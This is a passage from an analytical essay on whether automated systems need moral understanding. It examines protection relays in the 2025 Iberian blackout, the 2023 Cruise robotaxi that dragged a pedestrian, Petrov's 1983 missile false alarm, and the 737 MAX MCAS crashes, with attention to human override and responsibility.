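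The example also shows why an owner looking only at one plant could miss the danger. The first plant's limit seems prudent, and it does protect the plant. Its effect on the other nine shows up only when someone puts all the settings side by side. (Real grids are less orderly. A loss in one province affects the voltage more there than elsewhere, and many plants have nearly the same limit, so they may go together instead of one by one.)

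### Settings and blame in Spain

Spain's rules left little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which generators could disconnect. They allowed the main grid, nominally at 400 kV, to reach 435 kV at times, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The operator could therefore run the grid at a voltage at which some plants were allowed to disconnect.

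Some plants did not keep even to those limits. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some devices tripped immediately, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. The Spanish blackout is a less pure case than the toy cascade because, although the devices may have worked as set, some owners had apparently set them wrongly.

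The first major trip shows how hard it is to judge whether a disconnection was correct. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that when the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, below even the stricter Portuguese limit. But the protection measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, in the 220 kV network that connected the plants, where it was too high. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties, and that fast changes on the 400 kV side led to overvoltage on the 220 kV side. An operator could therefore have had acceptable readings for the main grid while plants were already disconnecting.

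The companies dispute who should have prevented this. Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses* reports that generating companies argue the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, knew about the voltage problems from earlier warnings. Red Eléctrica replies that power plants failed to absorb reactive power as required. It also blames the regulator, the CNMC, for leaving the voltage control rules unchanged since 2000. Cándido's *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* reports that the CNMC rejects this and says the existing means of control were sufficient.

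The panel's findings leave each side open to criticism. Several large conventional generators met their reference for reactive power less than 75% of the time, but the rules attached no economic consequence to this and did not specify how fast a plant should respond. Red Eléctrica switched its reactors by hand. The regulator had confirmed that 435 kV was permissible. The panel did not allocate liability. Doing so would have been awkward, since ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists staff of both Red Eléctrica and the CNMC among the panel's members, although experts from Austria and Hungary led it. Of these three problems, the voltage limits seem the hardest to blame on the generators. Even if every owner had followed the rules exactly, the grid could legally have reached 435 kV with almost no margin left. But the first trip came well below that voltage, so better limits alone might not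 have prevented the blackout.

The CNMC had opened 66 investigations by the time Cándido wrote. González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, quotes the regulator's caution that the cases do not in themselves attribute the cause of the blackout to the companies. Three of the cases concern very serious infringements, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the utility Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the first penalties are for minor infringements and cannot exceed €600,000. By comparison, the oil company Repsol had announced a claim of €175 million for its losses. The regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027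 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

### What a moral relay could do

Suppose the first plant in the toy cascade had a relay with moral understanding. Once the voltage reached 1.105, the relay would have perhaps a second to decide whether to disconnect to protect the plant or stay connected for everyone else's sake.

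Even a protection system that cared about the public would need many facts to know what to do, including the settings of the other nine plants, how its own plant's disconnection would affect the voltage, and how much damage another minute at 1.105 would do to the equipment. It might even disconnect out of concern for the public, because an undamaged plant can help to restore the grid afterwards. That argument has some merit, since replacing a large transformer can take far longer than restarting a grid.

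Even with all the facts, a relay that served only its own plant might still disconnect, like the inverter at Forsmark. People can fix this the same way, by deciding the priority beforehand and building it into the settings. Agreeing on the priority is harder on a grid, where the parts belong to owners with different interests. Someone has to decide how much risk to one company's equipment is acceptable to protect other people's power supply.

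Leaving that decision to each relay would probably be worse, both because it is more complicated and because the relays' behaviour would be less predictable than under a common rule. If the ten relays in the example each reasoned separately about the public good, they might reach different conclusions, and each would have to guess what the others would do.

Wallach would reply, as he did with Allen and Smit, that designers cannot foresee every situation. The Spanish blackout was at least partly foreseeable, though it was the first of its kind in Europe. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) describes abnormal voltage swings on 31 January, when a nuclear plant reached one of its operating limits, and again on 22 and 24 April. The panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe. The grid lacked warning of how fast the voltage was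 changing and equipment that could absorb reactive power quickly enough, and a machine could supply both without making moral evaluations.

Moral considerations matter more when a grid cannot supply everyone. Cutting off part of Ohio in 2003 might have saved tens of millions of people from losing power, but the people cut off would have suffered for the benefit of others. Utilities already make such choices through automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers they have designated beforehand. In New York, Consolidated Edison's equipment dropped over 40% of the utility's demand this way. A system with live information about who depended on electricity to breathe could perhaps choose better than a fixed list. But most of the improvement would come from the information, since people could decide in advance that such customers should lose power last.

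### Rules for staying connected

A ride-through requirement obliges a plant to stay connected through a disturbance. It specifies how far the voltage or frequency may depart from normal, and for how long, before the plant may disconnect. The time matters as much as the limit because it lets other plants correct the disturbance. In the toy cascade, suppose the first plant has to wait two seconds at 1.105 before it may trip, and the remaining plants can together lower the voltage by 0.006 within one second. The voltage returns to 1.099, just under the first limit, and no more plants disconnect.

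If the voltage did not come down, waiting would achieve nothing and would eventually ruin the equipment, so ride-through has to be combined with active voltage control. It also has to be enforced. The Task Force's first recommendation in 2004 was that governments make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Spain's experience suggests that a written rule isn't enough when nobody checks the settings at each plant.

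About a month after the blackout, Spain's regulator, the CNMC, approved a new version of operating procedure 7.4, which covers voltage control. Spain has since updated its procedures so that renewable plants can raise and lower their output gradually, according to pv magazine's *Installed BESS capacity in Spain grew by 589% since 2025 blackout* (2026). These plants can also increasingly help to control voltage. The regulator has stronger supervisory powers, and companies have to share more data in real time. Batteries can respond quickly to disturbances, and their capacity grew from 28 MW in April 2025 to 193 MW a year later, though this is still tiny compared with national demand of more than 25,000 MW.

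In March 2026 the panel went further and proposed that Spain keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other countries do. Generators would have to stay connected up to at least 435 kV, which would leave a margin of 15 kV where there had sometimes been none. The panel also recommended that reactors switch automatically, and that grid operators check that protection settings match the requirements and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before the same fault contributes to a blackout. It called for new technical requirements to make small solar installations stay connected during high voltage. This matters because neither the grid operator nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of the rooftop panels that tripped in 2025. Power Magazine notes that these recommendations are voluntary and that the panel has no mandate to follow up on them.

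## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

A driverless taxi has much more information to act on than a power-line relay, which responds to voltage and current. The taxi has cameras, a detailed street map, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and software that tracks nearby cars and people. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with this equipment hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled over, dragging her along the road. Its response to the collision depended on only a few of the things its sensors had recorded.

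The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), and had no passengers or safety driver. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to provide a technical analysis, and later released both documents (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the timelines from the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and is much more critical of the car's design.

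### The crash

The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, the taxi in the lane nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The woman stepped into this crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

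The times below are in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk, with the taxi moving at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane, with the taxi at 13.5 mph and still accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software first loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact, with the taxi at 18.4 mph |
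| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) between the two stops, reaching 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

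Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but its own calculation makes this hard to accept. A brake command 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her would have stopped it in time. A system that started reacting only when she landed in its lane would have been too late, but the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before she landed there. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes an average deceleration of just over half of *g*, which ordinary brakes can manage. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since Exponent allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake.

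Koopman also objects that the taxi had earlier accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was crossing its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the taxi sped up because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of its lane when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but she had only moved into the next lane. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked predicted paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route, so a likely collision a few feet away had no effect on the taxi's driving.

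### How the software put her in the wrong place

Exponent found no sensor, computer or software fault that could have contributed. The sensors had detected the woman more than half a minute before the crash, and the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian.

Tracking software generally works by matching each new detection to an object it detected a moment earlier. If the matches stop, it drops the object. After the Nissan hit the woman, she tumbled over its hood and roof, and the matches became intermittent. The software last labeled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead, not because the software was still tracking a person.

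The taxi's collision detection system then registered the impact and used the latest tracking data to determine which part of the car had hit the woman. The taxi's own body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore gave the wrong position for her, and the system classed a frontal collision as a side collision.

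Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much it mattered that the software lost track of her. Exponent argues that losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference to the dragging, because after a collision the software treats anything that is not a vehicle as if it were a person. Only her position was wrong. Koopman considers it inappropriate for a system to "forget" someone whom another car has just hit a few feet away. These accounts are compatible, since the program chose the response for a side collision because it had her position wrong, and nothing else in the program stopped the taxi from carrying out that response because it had lost track of her.

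### Why it pulled over

The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. Because it had classified this as a side collision, it instead began an outermost lane stop, a milder manoeuvre in which the taxi pulls over to the edge of the road. The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on the map, so the software treated the position as unsuitable. After a twentieth of a second, the taxi drove on to find a better one.

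There are good reasons to program a car to pull over. A car stopped in a traffic lane at night may be hit from behind, and it blocks other traffic, including ambulances. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as a way to reduce both safety risks and "other disruption". Koopman suspects that the second aim mattered. Cruise's taxis had already caused trouble in San Francisco by stopping in the road and getting in the way of emergency crews.

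Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the definition is weaker than the name implies, since it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car parked at the kerb meets this definition even if it injured someone on the way there. The manoeuvre protects people who might run into the taxi later, on the assumption that nobody is against or under it now. The programmers of the reactor that held still made a similar mistake about their safe state, although the danger there came from doing nothing, which is what the woman needed the taxi to do.

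The taxi stopped again because her body was resisting its motion. A front wheel spun, one of the rear wheels turned at a different speed from the others, and the software responded as it would to a malfunction in the car. Otherwise, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side could see her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

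### A person who is no longer visible

If the software had correctly identified which part of the taxi hit the pedestrian, the taxi would not have dragged her, since Exponent identifies this error as the root cause. A correct map would probably have prevented the dragging too, because the taxi would have stayed where it had stopped. So the taxi passes the first part of the test, but by the same kind of luck as the reactor with the false oil signal. If a taxi really did hit a cyclist with its side, and he fell in front of its rear wheel, the software could classify the collision correctly, select the milder response and still drive over him.

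Factual understanding would have protected the pedestrian better. The taxi's software didn't account for the basic fact that people still exist when nobody can see them. Psychologists call this object permanence, and babies begin to grasp it in their first year. The taxi had evidence that a woman was on the road, that a car had hit her, and that something had then appeared directly in front of the bumper. But its software had no lasting representation of her to connect these events.

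If a program does represent her as still existing, failing to detect her becomes useful evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that just after the impact there is a 10% chance that she is under the car and a 90% chance that she is lying somewhere in view of the sensors. Suppose also that the sensors detect a person in view 95% of the time. If they now detect nobody, the chance that she is under the car is

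$$P = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

The empty view has raised the chance from 10% to 69%, because she has to be somewhere and the sensors have checked most of the other places. A program that represents only what it currently detects would treat the same view as a clear road.

Programmers can build in this kind of persistence. When the sensors lose track of a person, the program can mark a region of the road as possibly occupied, enlarge it as time passes, and unmark each part only after the sensors have observed it clearly. The space under the car would stay marked because the sensors can't see it. But pedestrians often disappear behind parked vans, and a taxi that had to wait until it had accounted for every one of them would hardly move. Applying that requirement only after a collision would avoid most of this problem, since collisions are rare and a delay after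 one is easy to justify.

### When not knowing is a reason to stay put

A human driver could have avoided dragging her even without knowing where she was. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver might have wrongly thought that he had hit a dog or that the woman had rolled clear. But as long as he thought somebody might be under the car, he would have had a reason not to move it.

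The reason depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let $p$ be the chance that someone is under the car, $H$ the harm of driving with them there, and $W$ the harm of waiting. Moving makes sense only if

$$pH < W$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes (another invented figure), the driver should stay put unless $p$ is below 1 in 10,000. Better tracking can improve the estimate of $p$, but it can't determine the ratio of $H$ to $W$, which is a judgement about how much harm to a person matters compared with delayed traffic.

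Two failures led to the dragging, and correcting either would probably have prevented it. The software had the woman in the wrong place, and it acted on that poor guess as if it were certain, even though it was already treating her as a person. The taxi had no understanding of why doubt about a person's location should keep it still, but its designers did, and they could have programmed it to stay put after any collision with something that may be a person until a human had looked. Koopman similarly recommends that a car not move until the position of everyone nearby is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath.

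The rule would have added very little delay. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. A follow-up analysis, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

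This is probably right, but it assumes that the remote staff would have made the right decision. The video reached them with a delay, and notes from a Cruise meeting the next day record that they had classed the crash as a "minor collision". Someone who thought so might have let the taxi pull over. A rule requiring them to release the car unless they saw a problem would therefore repeat the software's mistake. They should have to establish where the injured person is before the car can move.

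### Who answers for it

Nobody can sensibly blame the taxi, for the reason Allen, Wallach and Smit gave about systems that do harm unknowingly. Responsibility usually passes instead to the people who made or used the machine. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers may be unable to predict or control learned behaviour, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they could neither foresee nor prevent.

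Some people at Cruise reasoned similarly about the crash. Koopman quotes staff who called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact, and someone described the scenario internally as an "insane hypothetical". Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an "edge case".

The usual reply to Matthias is that developers and operators remain answerable because they decide where to use a component they can't fully predict, how much will depend on it, and what will happen when it is wrong. This seems right about Cruise. The taxi used a learned model to predict how people and vehicles would move, but it pulled over because of the responses people had drawn up for different kinds of collision. A responsibility gap is a little more plausible for the acceleration towards the crosswalk, which did depend on a learned prediction, but somebody had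 still decided that a confident prediction was enough reason to speed up. Cruise also chose to run the taxis without safety drivers, which Koopman considers premature.

The crash was also foreseeable enough that no one can be excused for failing to anticipate it. Cruise later estimated that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is far more than one car will ever drive, but the recall covered 950 units of the software. If 950 taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles, and such a collision would happen once every two and a half months to two years. A company planning to expand to several more cities has to expect such collisions as part of its normal operations.

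Matthias's argument is stronger when applied to individual blame. The police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian. Within Cruise, responsibility was spread among the people who labelled the map, wrote the tracking software, chose how the car would respond to collisions and removed the safety drivers. Perhaps none of them did anything very bad. A company can still be answerable when no single employee deserves much blame, because it can pay compensation, repair its product or lose its permission to operate.

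On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment, which it can do immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country, and in November it issued the recall. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. The woman reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to ArcaMax.

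The financial penalties were mostly for Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about it, but Cruise didn't mention it to journalists or point it out when it briefed state and federal regulators. In the briefings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, over connections that kept failing, and waited for questions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, found that two of Cruise's written crash reports had also left it out, and imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million under a consent order.

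Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence didn't show an intention to mislead regulators, but Cruise later accepted a more damaging account. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000 and enter a deferred prosecution agreement to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. In Dennett's terms, the car had no guilty mind, but prosecutors found one in how Cruise reported the crash.

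The recall and the settlement addressed the injury, while the criminal charge concerned what Cruise reported. The focus of the charge could be taken as evidence for the gap, but a guilty mind is often easier to prove from a false report than from a bad design decision, whether or not the product can learn.

### What changed in later robotaxis

Cruise wrote new collision detection software and reported that the update would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. It installed the update on its human-supervised test cars and planned to install it on the driverless fleet before those cars returned to service. But the company left the robotaxi business, as NBC Miami notes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation that January, records that Cruise had stopped operating and that none of its driving software was still in use on public roads.

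A Zoox robotaxi showed a related weakness on 8 May 2025, when someone on an electric scooter ran into it while it was stopped in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi began to move but didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that when a Zoox vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second, its software could lose track of a person lying at certain points close beside it, and the vehicle could then drive on.

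Zoox judged that the danger did not exist at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff to investigate. This brings a human into the decision, as Koopman wanted, but an alert protects the person on the ground only if the car waits for the staff's answer. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the collision and had installed new software on every affected vehicle in use on public roads by 21 May.

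## The 1983 missile alarm and the 737 MAX: when people can overrule a machine

Unlike Cruise's taxi, the Soviet missile-warning system of 1983 let a person step in before anything irreversible happened. Its computers could raise an alarm but not launch a missile, and an officer judged whether the alarm was real.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Oko early-warning satellites. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, describes the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. A red screen showed the word "launch", the signal that an American missile had left its silo. The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike". Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and no missiles arrived.

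The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the satellite on watch, almost 32,000 km up, was viewing a missile base in Montana along a line that continued towards the sun. Its designers had chosen this low, grazing view so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight before it reached the infrared sensors. But there is much less air above high clouds to absorb the light, and near the equinox such clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensors. The reflections looked like the hot gas behind a missile, and as different clouds caught the sun, the computer counted more launches.

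On this account, the sensors measured the light correctly, but the program wrongly classified it as a launch. A second satellite with a different view would have helped where better sensors would not, and the Soviet Union apparently added such a satellite the next year.

### What Petrov's answer could change

Petrov had no power to launch missiles or to stop others from launching them, although popular accounts make him the last barrier between the alarm and a nuclear war. The BBC describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain in the climate of 1983, but *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, as saying, "Nobody would've pressed the button." According to Podvig, any launch alert went automatically to several higher command centres. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made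 it possible to transmit a launch order, and would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order itself. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, says in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* that the leaders would at least have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack.

Bruce Blair, a nuclear strategy expert and former American launch control officer, disagreed. In a television interview quoted by Bright Star Sound, which compiled press reports on the incident, he predicted that leaders would have retaliated if told of an attack with only a couple of minutes to decide.

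Podvig's view seems better founded because it rests on how the Soviet command system worked, while Blair's is a guess about how frightened people would have behaved. Still, frightened people do not always follow procedure. Earlier that month, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board after ground controllers confused it with an American spy plane. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the leadership might have issued the preliminary command, bringing its forces a step closer to launching. He probably prevented that step, which was important even though it falls short of saving the world.

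The details are less certain than most retellings suggest, because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret and nearly everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave many years later. He told the BBC he waited 23 minutes to be sure nothing had happened, but the Sun Journal, which carried a 2004 interview with him, gives 15. It also reports that his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook during the alarm.

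### Why most alarms would be false

Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. An illustrative calculation shows how low they can be even when an alarm system is very good. Suppose that a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on a given day, that the satellites always detect one, and that they give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is then

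$$P = \frac{0.000001}{0.000001 + 0.001} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. Over a million days, roughly 2,700 years, there would be one attack and a thousand false alarms. The system would be right on 99.9% of days and wrong nearly every time the siren sounded.

September 1983 was an exceptionally tense month, so one in a million may be too low an estimate of the chance of an attack. If an attack was 100 times more likely than that, the chance that the alarm was real rises to about 9%. Petrov's 50-50 estimate would be right only if an attack that day was as likely as a false alarm.

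He also had evidence beyond the alarm itself. His training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and the computer had counted five. Suppose that one real attack in a hundred would look this small, compared with half of all false alarms. Seeing only five launches then divides the odds of an attack by 50. A 9% chance falls to about 0.2%, and even 50-50 falls to 2%. (This is generous to Petrov, because he couldn't know that the count would stop at five.)

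The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because Petrov decided before the radars could have detected any missiles. Forden and colleagues estimate that the ground radars gave as much as 15 minutes' warning of incoming warheads and the satellites perhaps 30, so in a real attack the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided in under five minutes.

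Waiting for the radars would have been far more informative. If they also gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, the chance of a false alarm in the particular 15 minutes when missiles should appear would be only about one in 100,000. If both systems raised the alarm in the right order, the chance of a real attack would rise from one in a thousand to about 99%. This depends on the two systems having independent faults. Petrov's computer had put its alarm through 28 or 29 checks and rated its reliability "highest", but those checks would have added very little if they all examined the same flashes of light.

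### Evidence and conscience

Petrov gave conflicting accounts of his motives. In GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), which draws on an interview from the year before, he recalls telling himself that he would not be the cause of World War III, and thinking that the people across the ocean were like him and probably didn't want war. But when the Associated Press asked him about a similar line in a film about him, he said he had had no time for such thoughts. "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," he said in the interview, which The Times of Israel carried.

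The second explanation accounts for more of what he did. A refusal to be the cause of a war would have led him to dismiss a real attack just as readily as a false one, so it can't explain why he was right. He could tell the two apart because he knew American strategy and his own equipment. The British research institute Chatham House notes that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and that the satellite system had been rushed into service. He also found the alarm suspiciously strong and clear.

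Moral understanding may have affected how Petrov handled his doubts. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, yet he reported a false alarm in a firm voice. An officer who cared only about accuracy might have reported that he didn't know. But confirming a false attack might have helped to start a war, while dismissing a real one would have deprived the leaders of some minutes of warning, until the radars detected the missiles. Giving more weight to the risk of starting a war is a moral judgement, even if Petrov made it without putting it into words.

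He also needed the courage to say that the computer was probably wrong. He told the BBC that nobody would have criticized him for passing the alarm on, and he thought that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed it on.

Designers could have built most of Petrov's reasoning into the system. A rule that radar must confirm any alarm for fewer than, say, 50 missiles would have dealt with this one. Chatham House grants that programmers could include the number of missiles, but doubts that they could include every possibility. Nobody had listed sunlight on clouds, for example, but Petrov didn't know about the clouds either. He doubted the alarm because of what he knew about attacks and computers in general, and a rule can be general in the same way.

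### A machine that acted first

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, an automatic function moved the controls and the pilots had to undo its movements. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Java on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

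The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

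On flight 610, MCAS was using the left sensor, which was badly wrong. About two minutes into the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees nose-up and the right read 3 degrees nose-down, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The false angle also affected other instruments. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control how high they were. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took more than a minute to find it, and it didn't address the main danger. The Phnom Penh Post reported that KNKT found neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS.

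After the crew raised the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in a little over five minutes. Each time, the crew brought it back up with the electric trim switches, which move the stabilizer the other way. They could overrule MCAS only briefly because, according to KNKT's timings, it usually started again about five seconds after they stopped trimming.

The captain then handed control to the first officer. KNKT's timeline does not record him explaining what he had been doing to keep the aircraft level. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods, and the nose went down. The table covers the last 54 seconds of the recording. A lower stabilizer setting means more nose-down trim, and the force is how hard the first officer was pulling back on the column.

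| Seconds | Trim command | Stabilizer setting | Force on column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic nose-down, 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 8 | First officer nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 15 | Automatic nose-down, 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 17 | First officer nose-up, 5 seconds in all | 3.4 | |
| 27 | Automatic nose-down, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 36 | First officer nose-up, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 43 | Automatic nose-down, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
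| 46 | First officer nose-up, 2 seconds | | |
| 53 | Automatic nose-down until the recording ends | | |

Altogether, the automation trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. By the end he was pulling with 93 pounds of force (about 42 kg) while the aircraft fell at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

A correct measurement would have prevented the crash, because MCAS would not have activated. Comparing the two sensors, whose readings were 21 degrees apart, would also have prevented it. As with the disagreeing water gauges at Taum Sauk, the program wouldn't have needed to identify the faulty one. It could have switched itself off and left the pilots with an aircraft they could fly. Concern for the passengers would not have helped, because MCAS was already there to protect them from stalls.

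### What an override needs

Petrov decided in about five minutes, and the crew of flight 610 were in the air for 11. But he could spend that time thinking, while they had to fly the aircraft, talk to controllers, search for a checklist and correct the trim again every few seconds. People's ability to overrule a machine depends on how much time they have left to work out what is wrong, and on what happens if they hesitate. Petrov's computer could not launch anything while he hesitated, but the aircraft's nose went down if the pilots did.

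Independent evidence was available in both cases. Petrov could compare the alarm with what he knew about a first strike. On flight 610 the right-hand angle sensor was working, but the crew got no message that it disagreed with the left one. They saw only the effects on their speed and altitude readings, which led them to a checklist for a different problem.

Authority mattered less than one might expect. Captains have full authority over their aircraft, while Petrov was under instructions to rely on the computer's readouts. According to the Sun Journal, he had written the emergency protocol himself. He departed from it because he had reason to doubt the computer. The captain of flight 610 could have switched off the electric trim without asking anyone, but nobody had told him about the function that might make this necessary.

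The control also has to work. Petrov needed only a telephone. On the 737 MAX, cockpit switches cut the power to the electric trim, and the previous crew of the Lion Air aircraft had used them to stop the same fault the evening before it crashed. The pilots of Flight 302 also cut the power, as Boeing had by then told airlines to do. But this disabled their own trim switches too, leaving only a hand wheel, which they could not move at the speed they had reached. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), includes simulator tests of the forces needed on the column and the trim wheel.

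Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed. Ethiopia's investigator, EAIB, gave the probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down commands in response to the false angle (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). Its American counterpart, NTSB (2023), thought EAIB gave too little attention to human performance in its report. France's BEA (2023) accepted the findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did between when the sensor failed and when MCAS first activated.

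That criticism is reasonable, because better handling in those first minutes might have left the pilots with a slower aircraft and a wheel they could turn. But it doesn't excuse the design. A safeguard that works only if a startled crew does everything right within minutes will sometimes fail, and designers should expect that.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, Flightradar24 reports. According to Boeing, the revised MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false angle. Requiring agreement adds independent evidence, and limiting MCAS to one activation gives the crew time to think. Boeing also says the pilots can always overcome its command by pulling on the column, which is the most natural reaction to a falling nose.

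An easy override also makes it easier for operators to overrule a machine that is right, as they did when they cut back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island. A good display of independent evidence helps operators avoid both wrongly overruling a machine and wrongly trusting it, while a stronger override helps only when the operator is right.

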